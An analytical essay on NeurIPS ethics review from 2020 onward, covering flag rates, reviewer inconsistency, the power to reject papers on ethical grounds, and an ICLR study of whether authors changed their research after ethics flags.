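The 2020 figures don't measure whether flags found the right papers or changed research. Eleven of the 13 papers that reached ethics reviewers were rejected or accepted with conditions, so the reviewers usually found something to object to. But they saw only flagged papers that had strong technical reviews and, probably, an area chair who shared the concern. Prunkl and colleagues do not mention whether anyone searched the unflagged papers for problems, or how researchers responded to the four rejections.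 The evidence on these points comes from later years and applies to 2020 only where the reviewers and rules were similar.

### The 2021 redesign

In 2021 the organizers assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including those unlikely to be accepted on technical grounds. Bengio and colleagues wanted the review to educate authors, and thought that those with weak papers could use the advice in their next version. They argued that if ethics reviewers saw only papers likely to get in, the process would merely catch unethical content before publication.

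The organizers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and used an algorithm to match two of them to each flagged paper by expertise, which gave each person four or five papers. Their expertise did not match the flagged concerns very well. Ninety-two of the ethics reviewers knew about discrimination and bias, which technical reviewers named as a concern in 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, which came up in 28.

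Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. Most of the concerns were too minor to prevent publication. Ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion of harms or limitations, though some wanted new experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on sharing the data. NeurIPS accepted eight papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. These figures exclude a new track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organizers added to the ethics review after it had begun. Reviewers flagged ten papers in that track, and the conference rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

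### Why so few conditions in 2021?

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of the flagged papers, or about 42, and rejected one otherwise acceptable paper on ethical grounds. Nine of these roughly 43 papers (21 percent) were accepted with conditions or rejected, compared with 11 of 13 (85 percent) in 2020.

The 2020 filters may account for much of this apparently sudden turn to leniency. Counting only otherwise acceptable papers in 2021 roughly reproduces the filter for technical strength, but not the requirement that the area chair agree with the flag. Suppose area chairs in 2021 could have stopped any flag they found unconvincing, and had stopped 32 of the 43 without stopping any of the nine serious cases. Nine of the remaining 11 papers, or 82 percent, would then have been serious cases, which is close to the 2020 figure.

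Thirty-two is a lot to stop, however. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both saw no ethical issue about 35 percent of the time. At that rate, area chairs would have stopped about 15 of the 43. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in what counted as a condition for acceptance. In 2020 a condition could be as small as revising the broader impact section. In 2021 ethics reviewers often recommended that kind of change without making it a requirement, and the chairs set formal conditions only for concerns they thought critical. A paper accepted conditionally in 2020 could therefore have been accepted without conditions in 2021.

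### Two committees and three shared flags

The best evidence on whether reviewers flag the right papers comes from a 2021 experiment in which the program chairs tested how far acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. They chose 10 percent of submissions at random and assigned each to two separate committees of reviewers and chairs. Neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, which includes a short section on ethics flags.

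The experiment covered 882 papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews. The committees reading the originals flagged 23 of them, and the committees reading the copies flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

If the two committees had flagged papers at random at those rates, they would have both flagged only about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13 percent of the time. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about half the time, although acceptances are far more common than flags and some of that agreement is luck.

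The experiment cannot show which committee was right. Only one committee flagged each of 39 papers. In each case, that committee may have flagged a sound paper, the other may have missed a troubling one, or the paper may have been a close call. Reviewers on the same committee rarely agreed either. Bengio and colleagues found that 97 percent of flagged papers were flagged by just one reviewer, although nearly every submission had at least three reviewers.

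Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often, but far from always. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent of cases, neither did in about 35 percent, and they split on the remaining 26 percent. If they had answered at random, each finding an issue about half the time, they would have split on about half. For about a third of the papers, they also disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. A single ethics reviewer's verdict would therefore have been unreliable, which is one reason the number of ethics reviewers per paper in 2020 matters.

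Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results badly. They also flagged plagiarism, which was outside the scope of the ethics review, because the organizers had listed it on the form by mistake. The organizers probably did not make this mistake in 2020, when the question on the form mentioned unfair bias and harm and asked for a brief explanation.

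Troubling papers that nobody flagged are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for terms linked to surveillance and to generating faces or voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged, though Bengio and colleagues do not say how many. They recommended running such searches systematically so that ethics review would not depend entirely on reviewers noticing a problem, but a keyword search can find only the problems somebody thought to search for.

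Reviewers in 2020 were probably just as inconsistent. They came from the same research community, had even less experience of flagging, and had only two listed grounds for it. If so, chance played a large part in which papers reached the ethics reviewers, and some papers as troubling as the four rejected ones may have passed without a flag. Area chairs could filter out bad flags by not agreeing to them, but this did not help when reviewers failed to flag a paper.

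### The power to reject since 2021

The 2022 organizers had the same problems with more papers. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), the ethics review chairs that year, write in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. Reviewers had not chosen a category of concern for 115 of these, so somebody had to check them by hand. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all the flagged main-track papers. The organizers again used keywords to look for papers that reviewers had missed.

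In the datasets track, reviewers flagged 81 papers, and ethics reviewers confirmed an issue in 31. Four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but the track's own chairs made the final decisions. Luccioni and colleagues do not report those decisions, but they do mention that people were asking on the reviewing site whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, a question NeurIPS had answered in its call for papers two years earlier.

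NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji described it in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* as the result of several years' work and expected to keep revising it. The code gave reviewers a much longer list of standards than the two grounds they had in 2020. The version in force in 2026 covers consent, privacy, withdrawn datasets, surveillance and fair pay for research participants.

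NeurIPS (2023) reported that 502 of the 13,321 submissions to its two tracks were flagged in that year's ethics review. The rate had fallen from 4.37 percent in 2022 to 3.77 percent. Researchers may have been taking ethics more seriously, as the organizers believed, but nearly all of the drop was in the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25 to 11 percent. In the main track it fell only from 3.48 to 3.20 percent, and a new requirement to name at least one area of concern may have discouraged some reviewers from flagging papers without a reason. A lower rate could also mean that reviewers missed more problems. The 2022 figures are uncertain too, since the 2023 report lists 362 flagged papers in the main track for that year instead of 419. The report omits how many papers NeurIPS rejected or accepted on conditions in 2023.

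By 2024 the organizers described rejection as a last resort. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who led the ethics review that year, wrote in their call for volunteers that the process was not punitive, but that the program committee might in rare cases reject papers that had "grossly violated" the Code. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describes a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the ethics reviewer should "validate or disprove", so the organizers expected some flags to be wrong.

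Under the main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still lets program chairs reject papers on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", whatever their scientific quality, while ethics reviewers can only comment. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that authors whose papers were rejected this way in the past received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Under the Code, the conference also does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule is narrower than the 2020 wording about harm or injury, but harder to dispute.

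The larger change is in what reviewers do with a concern. In 2020 a "potential" concern was enough for a flag, and under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) reviewers were still supposed to flag papers with "ethical issues". On the 2026 form, reviewers should flag only major concerns that would justify rejection if correct. The form also has a separate option for major concerns that are clear enough to need no expert advice. The handbook's example is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. The reviewer should take such a paper straight to the area chair, so the conference could reject it without an ethics reviewer seeing it.

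Ethics now affects the overall score, although in 2020 reviewers were supposed to keep the two separate. In 2026 the top two scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and a reviewer can give the lowest score because of such considerations. Before the ethics review, NeurIPS asks reviewers not to both lower a paper's score and flag a major concern. But a paper can now be rejected largely for ethical reasons through a low score, and it might not be counted as a rejection on ethical grounds. Any later totals are therefore hard to compare with the four rejections in 2020. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), which covers 21,575 submissions, has no figures on ethics review.

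### What authors change after a flag

Authors are usually polite to ethics reviewers while the decision is pending. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, and 56 author replies. In every reply, the authors were open to at least some of the suggestions. But most of the suggestions were easy to accept. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding something to the paper, such as documentation or a discussion of misuse, and only six recommended removing something. NeurIPS did not check whether authors had followed the advice unless acceptance depended on it.

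*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines whether authors keep such promises after a rejection. The researchers used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, because it publishes every submission and its reviews, including for rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, 1,857 of which had been rejected or withdrawn.

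The researchers then looked for later public versions of those 1,857 papers. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting, so a search for titles alone would have missed many. The researchers searched a database of scholarly works for similar titles, surnames and abstract terms, kept the 601 best matches, and read each pair of papers to check that both came from the same project. That left 446 resubmissions. For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the paper in one of five categories.

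| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 370 of the 446 cases (83 percent), the authors did not change the methods and procedures at issue. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing identifying details from data, adding safety evaluations or obtaining approval from a review board.

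The 83 percent overstates how often flags failed, because some flags must have been mistaken, and a mistaken flag should not change the research. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue for 35 percent of flags. If the same share of the ICLR flags were baseless, about 290 well-founded flags would remain, and the 76 changes would be 26 percent of them, which is still low. In other cases, the reviewer may have wanted only a change of wording, as reviewers often did at NeurIPS.

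The flags may not have caused all 76 changes, either. Authors might have added a safety evaluation anyway, and Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones. To learn more about motives, they read the full review histories of 25 cases, chosen to cover different outcomes, and found that authors often made concessions to reviewers that were missing from the next version. Reviewers can still raise a score during the discussion, but after a rejection they cannot hold authors to those concessions. The consistency experiment suggests that the next conference's reviewers usually won't notice the same problem.

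They also invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another thought several criticisms were fair but described peer review as "really about an editorial process". This author's team had cut the part that reviewers focused on and rewritten the introduction, but had also gone beyond editing by recruiting 5,000 participants for a new round of annotation. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". These accounts fit the pattern in the larger sample, though three volunteers cannot show what most authors think.

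The study is also limited to ICLR, so the share may be different at NeurIPS, and to projects that reappeared in public. If a flag persuaded some authors to drop a project, which would be its strongest possible effect, that project is missing from the 446. The researchers confirmed resubmissions for only about a quarter of the 1,857 papers. The rest could include abandoned projects, papers still under private review, and papers that the search failed to find.

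At NeurIPS 2020, the findings apply best to flagged papers that were rejected on technical grounds, because their authors had a reviewer's complaint and no further reason to act on it. They apply less to the seven conditional acceptances, where the conference could withhold publication until the authors complied. The four papers rejected over ethics are in between. Rejection gave their authors a stronger reason to act than a single ethics comment among several technical ones, but they could still submit the same paper to another conference.

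Nishi and colleagues propose closing that gap by requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit, and to state whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without showing the old review to the new technical reviewers. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, so this separation would matter there. Mistaken flags would also follow a paper from one conference to the next, so authors would need a real chance to get them dismissed. Nishi and colleagues also want an ethics check before the full paper is due, while authors can still change how they collect their data.
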